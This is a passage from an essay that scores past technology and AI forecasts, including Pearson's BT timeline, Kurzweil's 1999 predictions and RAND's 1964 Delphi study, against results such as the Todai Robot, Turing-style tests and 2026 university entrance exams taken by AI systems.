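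In June 2015 it took a commercial mock version of the multiple-choice test that Japanese universities share. NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) lists its marks beside the students' averages:

| Paper (maximum mark) | Robot | Student average |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 90 | 105.4 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 75 | 45.5 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 77 | 42.8 |
| English, written (200) | 80 | 86.0 |
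| English, listening (50) | 16 | 24.6 |
| Physics (100) | 42 | 49.4 |
| Japanese history (100) | 55 | 46.6 |
| World history (100) | 76 | 45.9 |
| Total (950) | 511 | 416.4 |

The average total is lower than the sum of the paper averages, presumably because different groups of students took different papers. Japanese schools convert such totals to a "deviation value". The average is 50 and every ten points is one standard deviation, according to Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project. The robot's total gave it 57.8, which would put it in about the top 22% if the marks followed a bell curve. NII calculated that it had at least an 80% chance of a place at 474 of 750 universities.

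The University of Tokyo also sets its own written exams. On a 2015 mock of the mathematics exam for science applicants, the robot scored 2 out of 120, or 20 if markers gave full credit for its working. Students averaged 31.

The program also had human help. Researchers translated every physics question into a form it could process and corrected some of its readings of the mathematics questions. In 2016 it scored 70 and 59 on the two multiple-choice mathematics papers with these corrections, but only 43 on each without them.

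Noriko Arai, who led the project, thought the robot did not understand what it read. Kuwahara (2018) described in *The Limits of AI* how it wrote essays by searching textbooks and Wikipedia, arranging sentences it found there and polishing the result. The essays were still better than most students'.

Pearson's 2002 prediction was wrong, because no computer matched people in overall intelligence by the end of 2015. The best evidence for the date is the Todai Robot, which scored higher than the average school-leaver on a broad exam that year. However, it used different programs for different subjects, needed people to help them read the questions, and failed the harder papers. The students it outscored could also hold a conversation, learn a new game from a friend and get to the exam on their own.

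### The 2020 date

In May 2005, Pearson said a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence could be made before 2020. By 2020, machines had passed both of the reading tests they had failed in 2016. The Allen Institute's system, Aristo, scored more than 90% on New York's eighth-grade science exam and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade exam (for students aged 17 or 18). *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) states that these scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

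The best score on 273 of the original Winograd questions rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that this did not show that the models had common sense, although two of them had helped to design the challenge. One reason was that 37 of the questions could be answered from word associations. For instance, in a sentence about a tree that falls through a roof, "repaired" goes with roofs much more often than with trees. Another reason was that the models' huge training texts may have revealed some of the answers. When other researchers corrected for such problems, the scores fell sharply.

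The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that people would find clever techniques for passing the test without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues accepted that he had been right. His objection applies to any forecast judged by a single test. Once researchers aim at the test, passing it becomes weaker evidence of the general ability it was meant to measure.

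GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was the most general system of its time. People could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it added two four-digit numbers correctly only about a quarter of the time. Neither GPT-3 nor any earlier machine had superhuman general intelligence.

This does not strictly refute Pearson, because he said only that such a machine was possible, and nobody can show that an unbuilt machine was impossible. If he was predicting that someone would build one, the part about intelligence was wrong.

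The part about consciousness can't be scored, because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. On some theories, a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, for example by making the same information available to many specialised parts at once, and a computer could do that. According to integrated information theory, however, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects in the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while simulating a whole brain.

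Asking a machine whether it is sentient does not settle the question. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded from conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient. Google reviewed his evidence and disagreed. A program that has learned from what people write will describe feelings as people do, whether or not it has any. Pearson wanted an aircraft's computer to fear a crash, but an observer could tell only that it flew cautiously, not whether it was afraid.

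### Scoring the BT timeline's AI entries

The timeline's entries on AI are narrower than Pearson's headline claims, and some are nearly checkable. All of the windows below have closed.

**Chatbots that 95% of people cannot distinguish from a person (2006–2010).** Since the early 1990s, programs had tried to pass as human in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test. The best-known claim of success came in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. That is far below 95%. Kocijan and colleagues call the program "clearly non-intelligent".

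A better candidate is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. If 95% of people could only guess and the rest always knew, they would identify the person 52.5% of the time. These judges did so 27% of the time, so GPT-4.5 met the standard, at least in short chats. Judges with more time or experience might have detected it. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites an earlier online test of GPT-4 in which people familiar with language models detected it more often.

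**GCSE (2008–2012) and A level (2011–2015).** The Todai Robot arguably reached both levels. In 2015 it scored 76% in world history on a test for students about two years older than GCSE candidates, although GCSE history, unlike that test, requires written answers. In 2016 it scored 80 out of 120 on a mock of the University of Tokyo's written mathematics paper for science applicants, on which students averaged 31. It solved four of the six questions without human help after someone had typed them in. The paper is at least as hard as A-level mathematics, though it covers fewer topics.

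A stricter standard would require one system to pass written exams in several subjects. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had done this, earning the top mark on the Advanced Placement exams in biology, statistics and American history. American pupils take these exams at about the same age as British pupils take A levels.

**Degree (2013–2017).** An AI can gain a degree only if a university enrols it, and a refusal would not show that it lacked the ability. Ability is easier to judge. In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported that they had secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of invented students. Markers noticed 6% of the submissions, and on average they gave GPT-4's answers higher marks than real students' answers. Passing some modules is less than completing a degree, but it is the kind of evidence needed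 to judge this prediction.

**Most software written by machine (2013–2017).** Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for a processor, had written most machine code for decades before 2005, so if their output counts, the entry was true before BT published it. If "software" means the text that programmers write, the entry was false in 2017, four years before the first widely used AI coding assistant. In October 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, so even a leading AI company was well short of half. Nobody counts the code written worldwide, so it is impossible to say when the entry came true, if it has.

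**Machine knowledge exceeding human knowledge (2016–2020).** This entry is hard to test because knowledge has no unit of measurement. Computers store more text than any person could read, but they already did in 2005. If the entry means knowledge that machines discovered before people did, there was very little of it in 2020. Most of the information in a language model came from human writing, and it is unclear whether to count that as machine knowledge or human knowledge.

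| Entry | End of window | First system that arguably met it | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots indistinguishable from people | 2010 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | 15 |
| GCSE | 2012 | Todai Robot, 2015; strictly, GPT-4, 2023 | 3 or 11 |
| A level | 2015 | Todai Robot, 2016; strictly, GPT-4, 2023 | 1 or 8 |
| Degree | 2017 | GPT-4, 2024, on ability only | 7; the award itself cannot be decided |
| Most software written by machine | 2017 | Cannot be decided | At least 7, unless compilers count |
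| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2020 | Cannot be decided | – |

Half of the timeline's 2011–2015 entry on expert systems can be judged true or false. The Todai Robot might count as better than average at logic, but "average human learning" could mean how much a system learns or how quickly it learns. AlphaGo Zero learned more about Go than any person has, but from far more games than anyone could play.

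In the timeline, an AI earns a PhD and wins a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, so neither prediction has expired. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize was awarded for work on an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it went to two of the people who built the system. The other half went to a biochemist.

None of the timeline entries with a datable result came true on time. The delays for the exams depend more on how strict the scorer is than on any doubt about what the machines did. A lenient scorer would say the timeline was nearly right about A levels, while a strict one would say it was eight years out.

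### Where leading systems stand in late 2026

The Todai Robot never passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, but a general-purpose chatbot did. LifePrompt, a Japanese AI company, has given the exam to OpenAI's latest model each year since 2024. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed in 2024, passed in 2025 and beat every human applicant in 2026. In 2026 it scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, where the best applicant scored 453, and 452 on the humanities exam, where the best applicant scored 434. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. ChatGPT's 2025 pass came four years after the Todai project's target date.

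ChatGPT improved especially fast in mathematics. It scored 38 out of 120 on the paper for science applicants in 2025 and full marks in 2026, according to News On Japan's *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Applicants of Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams*. On the multiple-choice test that universities share, it scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*.

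Other systems have gone beyond school mathematics. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had each achieved full marks at the world's most prestigious mathematics contest, a first for AI, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. By October, mathematicians were reacting to announcements that AI had solved problems that had defeated people. The French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2022, said "All the avenues of research I had are now gone" in Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*.

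History essays show how uneven these abilities are. In 2026, the model that beat every applicant overall scored only 15 out of 60 on Tokyo's world history paper. LifePrompt's study found that the model had extensive knowledge but was poor at organising a written answer. Ten years earlier, the Todai Robot had scored 16 out of 60 on a mock of the same paper. Students averaged 14.5 on that mock, no better than the machines. The papers and markers were different, so the one-mark difference between the machines is not meaningful. Over those ten years, machines went from two-thirds of the marks in mathematics to full marks, but these scores show no gain in history essays.

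Results also vary from one product to another. In November 2026, Jung compared three AI systems on South Korea's university entrance test (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). A paid model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly, by its own estimate in less than five minutes. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Settings and timings differed in this reporter's trial, so it doesn't rank the companies, but it does show that someone who used only the free product could reasonably have a lower opinion of AI than someone who paid.

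Naam objected that benchmarks are tidier than most work, and the same is true of exams, which provide all the necessary information, last a few hours and have known answers.

### Whether human-level AI has arrived

People who agree about all of these results still disagree about what to call them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema in October 2023 that artificial general intelligence was "already here". They compared the language models of the time with the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were slow and unreliable but already had the essential property, generality. They considered the models general because they could attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, including tasks they had not been specifically trained to do. In their view, a system can make errors and still be generally intelligent.

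Kocijan and colleagues, including the prominent AI critic Gary Marcus, took the opposite view in 2022. They wrote that commonsense reasoning remained a major unsolved problem, and that AI systems made errors too often and too badly for people to rely on them without a great deal of help. Some of their evidence is out of date because they wrote before GPT-4, but this affects their main argument less, since it concerns what a test score can prove. Satoshi Kurihara, head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made a related point about the 2026 exam results. The Straits Times reports his view that people and AI should not compete on the same field, because AI excels at absorbing existing data.

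Arai thought that a machine could pass exams without understanding the questions, so she tested whether students understood them. In one question on her reading test, students read that "Alex" is a nickname for both Alexandra and Alexander, then chose Alexandra's nickname from four options. According to Kuwahara, only 38% of junior high school students and 65% of high school students chose "Alex". On inference questions, around half of those tested did no better than guessing. If human-level AI requires reliable understanding of a short text, many people would not meet that standard either. Arai came to think well of the newer systems. In 2023 ACM, a society for computing professionals, published notes on an interview with her in which she suggests that the Todai Robot could pass Tokyo's exam if it were combined with ChatGPT.

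Forecasters who expect very rapid progress also think the decisive threshold has yet to be reached. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it would have to do far more than score higher than people on tests.

The disagreement comes partly from the word "exceeds", which implies that intelligence is a single quantity. People and machines have many abilities, so comparing them overall requires a rule for combining those abilities. The Todai Robot's 2015 marks give different results under different rules. By total marks, it beat the average student by 511 to 416. By number of papers, it tied, with four above the student average and four below. It failed if a machine must be at least average on every paper. Without mathematics, where it had help with the questions, it scored 359 marks on the other six papers, while the student averages add up to 358.

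The rule also has to specify which people and which tasks count:

| Meaning of "computers match or exceed people" | End of 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than anyone at some difficult task | True | True |
| Higher total than the average student on a broad written exam | True of the Todai Robot, with human help | True |
| Higher total than the best applicants to a leading university | False | True |
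| At least as good as an average adult at every intellectual task | False | Disputed |
| Able to replace a company's best researchers entirely | False | False, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues |

In most people, these abilities tend to go together. Someone who gets full marks in Tokyo's mathematics paper can almost certainly write a passable history essay and work for a week without supervision, so an exam is a reasonable guide to their other abilities. The link is weaker in machines, so a high mark is weaker evidence that a machine can do the other things a student with that mark could do.

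Pearson's wording best fits the middle of the table. In 2000 he expected machines to catch up "in overall terms" with a few exceptions, so one weak subject would not count against him. If a broad written exam is a fair measure and the best applicants are the standard, the prediction for 2015 came true in 2026, eleven years late. But the 2002 passage also included machines designing their own successors by 2015. By METR's estimate, AI was speeding up that work at Anthropic in November 2026, but people were still doing part of it.

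## Scoring individual futurists

Pearson was wrong about 2015, but a single miss is a poor guide to how much to trust his 2050 date. The share of all his predictions that came true would be a better guide. Publicity for Pearson puts that share at about 85%.

### The 85% claim

Trusted Reviews credited Pearson with "over 85% accuracy at the 10-year horizon" in 2015, when he said that a conscious computer smarter than people could exist within ten years. In an interview about his career after he left BT, Pearson said that nobody can be right every time, but that 85 to 90% accuracy is achievable over ten years because progress in technology is fairly predictable. He had tried computer modelling and found it of limited use because a forecaster never knows all the variables.

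Neither interview lists the predictions behind the figure. To check it, an outsider would need the date and wording of every ten-year prediction Pearson made, and would need to know who marked them and whether a late or partial success counted. The number of predictions also matters. The 95% confidence interval for his underlying accuracy would run from 62% to 97% if he was right about 17 out of 20, but from 79% to 90% if he was right about 170 out of 200. Pearson may have published a tally somewhere, but neither interview mentions one.

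Two of Pearson's later forecasts ran to 2025, so anyone can now try to score them. In one, he said only that a conscious computer "could" exist by then, so no outcome would have proved him wrong. The other was wrong. According to the speaker agency Champions Speakers, he said in 2017 that smartphones would be obsolete by 2025, but people bought more than a billion of them in 2025. This miss does not refute the claim of 85% accuracy, because a forecaster with that record would still be wrong about one time in seven.

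### Two lists from the BT timeline

The BT timeline is the nearest thing to a public list of Pearson's predictions, although he shared the editing and many entries came from other people. Two of its shorter lists, Demographics and Space, contain 17 entries whose windows have closed. The scores below are the author's own, based on widely reported figures such as the UN's population estimates. An entry is a hit if it first came true inside its window, early if it came true before the window opened, and late if it came true after the window closed but before the end of 2026.

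| Entry | Window | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographics** | | | |
| Less than 20% of UK workforce in manufacturing | 2006–2010 | Already below 15% in 2005 | Early |
| World population reaches 7 billion | 2008–2012 | 2011 | Hit |
| India's population reaches 1.2 billion | 2008–2012 | 1.21 billion in the 2011 census | Hit |
| World population growth slows to 1% | 2008–2012 | About 2020 | Late |
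| Asia-Pacific overtakes US in internet users | 2008–2012 | Before 2005 | Early |
| AIDS deaths peak at 1.7 million | 2008–2012 | Peaked around 2004, at two million or more | Miss |
| 60% of people live in cities | 2011–2015 | 54% in 2015, still below 60% in 2026 | Miss |
| China's GDP overtakes the EU's | 2013–2017 | Depends on how the two are compared | Undecidable |
| 400 million people live in cities of over 10 million | 2013–2017 | 453 million in 2014 | Hit |
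| Half the world has internet access | 2013–2017 | 2018 | Late |
| Androids form 10% of the population | 2016–2020 | Nowhere near | Miss |
| **Space** | | | |
| Private mission to examine an asteroid for mining | 2011–2015 | One launched in 2025 and lost contact | Late |
| Prize claimed for first private orbital trip | 2011–2015 | A private crew reached orbit in 2021, but the prize had expired | Miss |
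| Hotel in orbit | 2013–2017 | None | Miss |
| Scramjets launch space-planes | 2013–2017 | None | Miss |
| Helium-3 mining on the Moon | 2016–2020 | None | Miss |
| Sweeper craft clear up space junk | 2016–2020 | Trials, and one dead satellite towed away in 2022 | Miss |

Several of these scores are open to argument. In 2017 China's economy was about 30% smaller than the EU's at market exchange rates, but estimates made at the time that adjusted for China's lower prices put it ahead from about 2015. The timeline's prediction could refer to either measure. The UN's estimate of 1.7 million AIDS deaths in 2011 fits the number in the AIDS entry, but deaths had been falling for years by then.

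The hit rate depends heavily on the rule:

| What counts as correct | Demographics (of 11) | Space (of 6) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true inside the window | 3 | 0 | 18% |
| True by the end of the window | 5 | 0 | 29% |
| True within two years of the end | 6 | 0 | 35% |
| True by late 2026 | 7 | 1 | 47% |
| True by late 2026, with every doubtful case counted as true | 9 | 3 | 71% |

The same 17 entries can therefore give figures from 18% to 71%, depending on the scoring rule. None of the rules gives 85%, but the entries are too few, and too loosely attributable to Pearson, to disprove a claim about his personal record.

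Five entries were true by the end of their windows, but four of them were also easy. Two were true before BT published them, and another two needed only arithmetic. The world had about 6.5 billion people in 2005, and at the timeline's growth rate of 1.3%, the population would pass 7 billion in just under six years, in 2011. A similar calculation works for India. Only the entry on giant cities required some judgement. Without the four easy entries, the strict hit rate is one in 13, or 8%.

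The two lists fared differently because demographic trends are easier to predict than new products. Populations change slowly, and demographers can already count most of the people who will be alive in ten years. An orbiting hotel requires somebody to solve the engineering problems and find enough paying customers. The entry on androids was listed among the demographic trends, but it also concerned a product that nobody had built, and it failed by a wide margin.

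### One book, marked four times

Kurzweil has published predictions in enough detail for others to check. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years, and he has scored the predictions for 2009 himself twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he told a blogger in January 2010 that there were 108 of them, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

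Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the existing ratings and recruited volunteers online. He split the predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 assessments between them. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they wished on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group marked them through Youtopia, a volunteering website, where people could choose which statements to assess. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives both sets of results:

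| Grader | Number of predictions | True, wholly or mostly | False, wholly or mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

Kurzweil's allowance for predictions that came true late explains little of the gap between his score and the one from Armstrong's volunteers. It added only eight percentage points to his October score, and the volunteers were also lenient about dates. Their instructions, reproduced in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, gave every prediction two extra years, until 2011.

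Vague wording matters far more. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and bought jackets with pockets for gadgets. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and marked this essentially correct, partly by counting a desk printer and each processor core as computers. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were in common use, though he cited a forecast that one type would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

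Armstrong's instructions were meant to prevent this kind of rescue. The volunteers had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and could not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. This standard is sensible because a forecast is useful only to people who do not yet know the outcome. Wording that fits many outcomes gives them nothing to act on, even if one of those outcomes later happens.

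Partial credit accounts for some of the remaining difference. The volunteers rated predictions clearly true or clearly false in about 59% of their assessments, and "weakly" true or false in about 29%. A grader who counts every weak rating as a success will produce a much higher score than one who requires complete accuracy.

People also disagree about how to divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads were still mostly conventional. One grader marked the first statement false and the second true. Counting them separately gives a score of 50%, although the only surprising part was wrong. The outcomes of predictions can also be linked. A reader pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, one for each successive minute, and nearly all would be right or nearly all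 wrong. So 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 unrelated ones would.

Kurzweil reasonably complained that some critics listed a handful of his failures and ignored everything else. The blogger he answered in January 2010 had picked out seven. Armstrong's exercise avoids this objection by covering the whole set of predictions, but volunteers may not know about the newest products, and nobody scored other people's predictions for comparison. One reader suggested using a 1998 book by a man who claimed to see the future psychically, which would at least show how many dated predictions about technology come true without technical insight.

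The graders were also told not to penalise trivial predictions. In the IEEE Spectrum critique, the science journalist John Rennie objected that loopholes made most of Kurzweil's predictions almost impossible to prove wrong, and that the clearest successes often lacked originality. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting in a 1990 book that the public would use computer networks every day. Rennie noted that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. Kurzweil's forecast was right, but it required less foresight than readers unaware of the French system might think.

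### Whether late arrivals should count

Kurzweil defends predictions that come true late with the example of a bet he made in 2002. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor will have won the money. But he thinks his view of the future will have been essentially correct, because his critics expected the event centuries later or never.

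This argument is good when people disagree about whether something can happen at all, but much weaker when the date matters. An investor who backs a product four years too soon can lose everything, and Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because of bad timing. For Pearson's prediction, a delay would matter to anyone hoping to be downloaded before dying. In 2010, Kurzweil also used the argument to give himself credit for 12 predictions because he expected them to come true soon, so his score depended partly on new forecasts that nobody had checked.

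The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids most of these disputes by fixing the form of his predictions in advance. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explains the three labels he uses for his forecasts from January 2018. "BY" sets a latest date, "NET" ("no earlier than") sets an earliest date, and some forecasts have both, which makes a window. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means after 31 December 2049. He colours each prediction once events have settled it. These labels would clearly distinguish Pearson's "by 2015" from his "any time after 2015".

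### Harsher and kinder verdicts

In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu rated Kurzweil's predictions only 7% accurate. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence that he was 86% accurate. That list draws on several books and differs from the set Armstrong scored, so Luu's 7% and Armstrong's 42% are not directly comparable.

Luu worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people who would suit his argument. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy score of 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had made mostly predictions that were too vague or too distant to score. Luu then looked for people with better records, and gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. He chose this second group from memory, which he admits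 could bias the comparison. Caplan's hit rate also means little by itself, because he earned it largely by betting against other people's rash predictions and so was usually defending the likelier outcome.

Luu thought that the poor forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes, while the better ones knew their fields in depth. His main example is Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure came mostly from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching more than a year per year to 2029. He had extended a trend without asking what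 caused it, and anyone who uses the growth of computing power to predict when uploading will arrive risks making the same mistake.

Arb Research, a consultancy, reached a milder conclusion the same year about the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study. *The track record of futurists seems fine* explains that he wanted people who had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI, and who were not famous merely for having guessed right. Arb examined their non-fiction predictions, many of which looked 50 years or more ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got closer to 35%.

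Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the writers' record as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky was more positive on his blog, Cold Takes, where he called their record "fine" and was impressed that many of Asimov's successes had not been obvious. He admitted that there was no clear benchmark for "fine".

Arb's scale gave two points for a prediction that was clearly right, one for an ambiguous case or near miss, and none for one that was clearly wrong. The work took one person about eight weeks, including five to collect the predictions. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether AI models could extract and score predictions with less human work. Even with an agreed scale, the list of predictions and their scores depend on which person or model reads the text. In a newspaper article by Asimov, Arb found 14 predictions and a model found 15.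 Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. An earlier model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different attempts.

Luu and Karnofsky disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thinking about the distant future is worthless, and a hit rate near 50% on non-obvious predictions is enough to show that it is not. Luu wanted to know whose methods to copy, and compared futurists with people who understood their industries much better. They also studied different people. The records of Karnofsky's three writers show at most that some long-range forecasters do reasonably well, and are no evidence that professional futurists in general do.

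Other records are mostly closer to Luu's end of the range. Clearer Thinking, which publishes on reasoning and decision-making, checked 43 of Elon Musk's dated predictions and found that about 16% came true on time. The futurist Jim Carroll writes in *Anyone can make a prediction* that audiences almost never later check what speakers like him told them. He reviewed twenty years of his own talks, industry by industry, and found that he had often been right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed. Because he graded himself, his successes deserve some caution, but he had no obvious reason to invent the delays.

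### From ten years to forty-five

Even if Pearson's 85% is accurate, it covers ten-year forecasts, and his prediction about downloading looked 45 years ahead. The best argument for trusting that prediction is that the same skills apply, since someone who is usually right at ten years presumably understands how research becomes a product and which obstacles engineers can overcome. Arb's writers were right about half the time at much longer range, without any known record of success at ten years. If Pearson's accuracy fell by 15% with each further decade, he would still be right about 48% of the time at 45 years (0.85^4.5).

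Kurzweil's record suggests a steeper fall in accuracy. Armstrong repeated his exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 34 volunteers marked 105 statements on the same five-point scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12% true and 12% weakly true, against 52% false and 15% weakly false. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance, and they marked all five false.

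The share that was at least weakly true therefore dropped from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty. If Pearson's 85% shrank in the same proportion every decade, it would fall to about 12% at 45 years. This is a rough illustration, because it rests on two points from one forecaster, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were more ambitious than those for 2009. The gap between 48% and 12% shows how much the estimate depends on the rate of decline, which nobody has measured for Pearson.

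An average over many predictions would also overstate the chances of uploading. Uploading is more like the entries in the Space list, which needed new inventions and a great deal of money, than like the growth of India's population. Pearson followed research projects as they started, which suited nearer dates better. In 2005 he could see many of the projects that would lead to the products of 2015, but not most of the work that uploading would require, because nobody had begun it. A good ten-year record would be evidence that he judged existing research well, but that skill helps little with predictions that depend on research nobody has started.

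Pearson also had little chance to learn from mistakes at that range. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that experts' judgement about AI dates was generally unreliable and that forecasters of every kind should be less certain. Armstrong thinks expert judgement is especially poor where experts do not quickly find out whether they were right. Pearson became a futurologist in 1991, so by his Observer interview in 2005 he could have checked ten-year forecasts only from his first four years in the job. Any 45-year forecast he made in 1991 cannot be checked until 2036.

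## Studies of how old technology forecasts turned out

One person rarely leaves enough long-range forecasts to assess, so some researchers have pooled and checked old forecasts from many people. Depending on the study, between 14% and 76% of forecasts for more than ten years ahead came true. Much of that difference comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and how they scored them.

### A hundred innovations from 1967

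In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the 20th century. Kahn's biographer considered the book the most important single work in futurology, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. They judged fewer than half of the innovations good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but none of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. Albright argued that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for long enough for forecasters to see the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

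The economist John Kay pointed out that nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. Automated department stores had become feasible, but shoppers did not want them. He thought electronics was the only area where someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have underestimated progress.

The main weakness of Albright's exercise is that the list gives no date or probability for each item, so the panel had to decide what "good and timely" meant. Still, the words "very likely" allow a rough check on confidence. The two forecasters applied them to 100 items and fewer than half happened, so they were overconfident, whatever percentage they had in mind.

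### The Delphi method and RAND's forecasts of 1964

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that advised the military, developed the Delphi method to collect expert opinion without a meeting. In a meeting, a persuasive speaker can sway the others, people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and many drift towards the majority. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously. The organisers then send a summary of the answers, with reasons for the unusual ones, to all the experts, who can change their estimates.

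Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to make forecasts up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

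The science panel first suggested breakthroughs, which the organisers cut to a list of 49. Members then gave the probability that each one would happen in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member thought the event had an even chance of happening, and took the median of those years. They also reported the quartiles, the dates between which the middle half of the answers fell. In later rounds they asked people with unusual dates to explain them and passed the explanations on.

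Estimates in Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study could move by decades within a few months. The median date for wide social acceptance of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer could not say why. They had reworded the question between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed. Agreement in a Delphi study may therefore mean that the experts have learned from each other, or only that they now understand the question the same way.

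Two of the forecasts bear directly on Pearson's. The automation panel considered a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. By "understand", the panel meant that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the world in 2000 includes such "high-IQ machines", but no machine could do this by then. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal sections of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. On that evidence the forecast came partly true, 23 years late. A strict scorer would also want a full test, with diagrams and with questions that were not in the machine's training data.

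The other forecast was that people would extend their intelligence through a direct link between the brain and a computer. Gordon and Helmer put it to two panels. The science panel's median was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". The automation panel's median was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. In 2004, before either median date, a paralysed American named Matthew Nagle used such a link, through electrodes in his brain, to move a computer cursor. Implants of this kind restore lost abilities, but nobody has yet used one to make a healthy person more intelligent.

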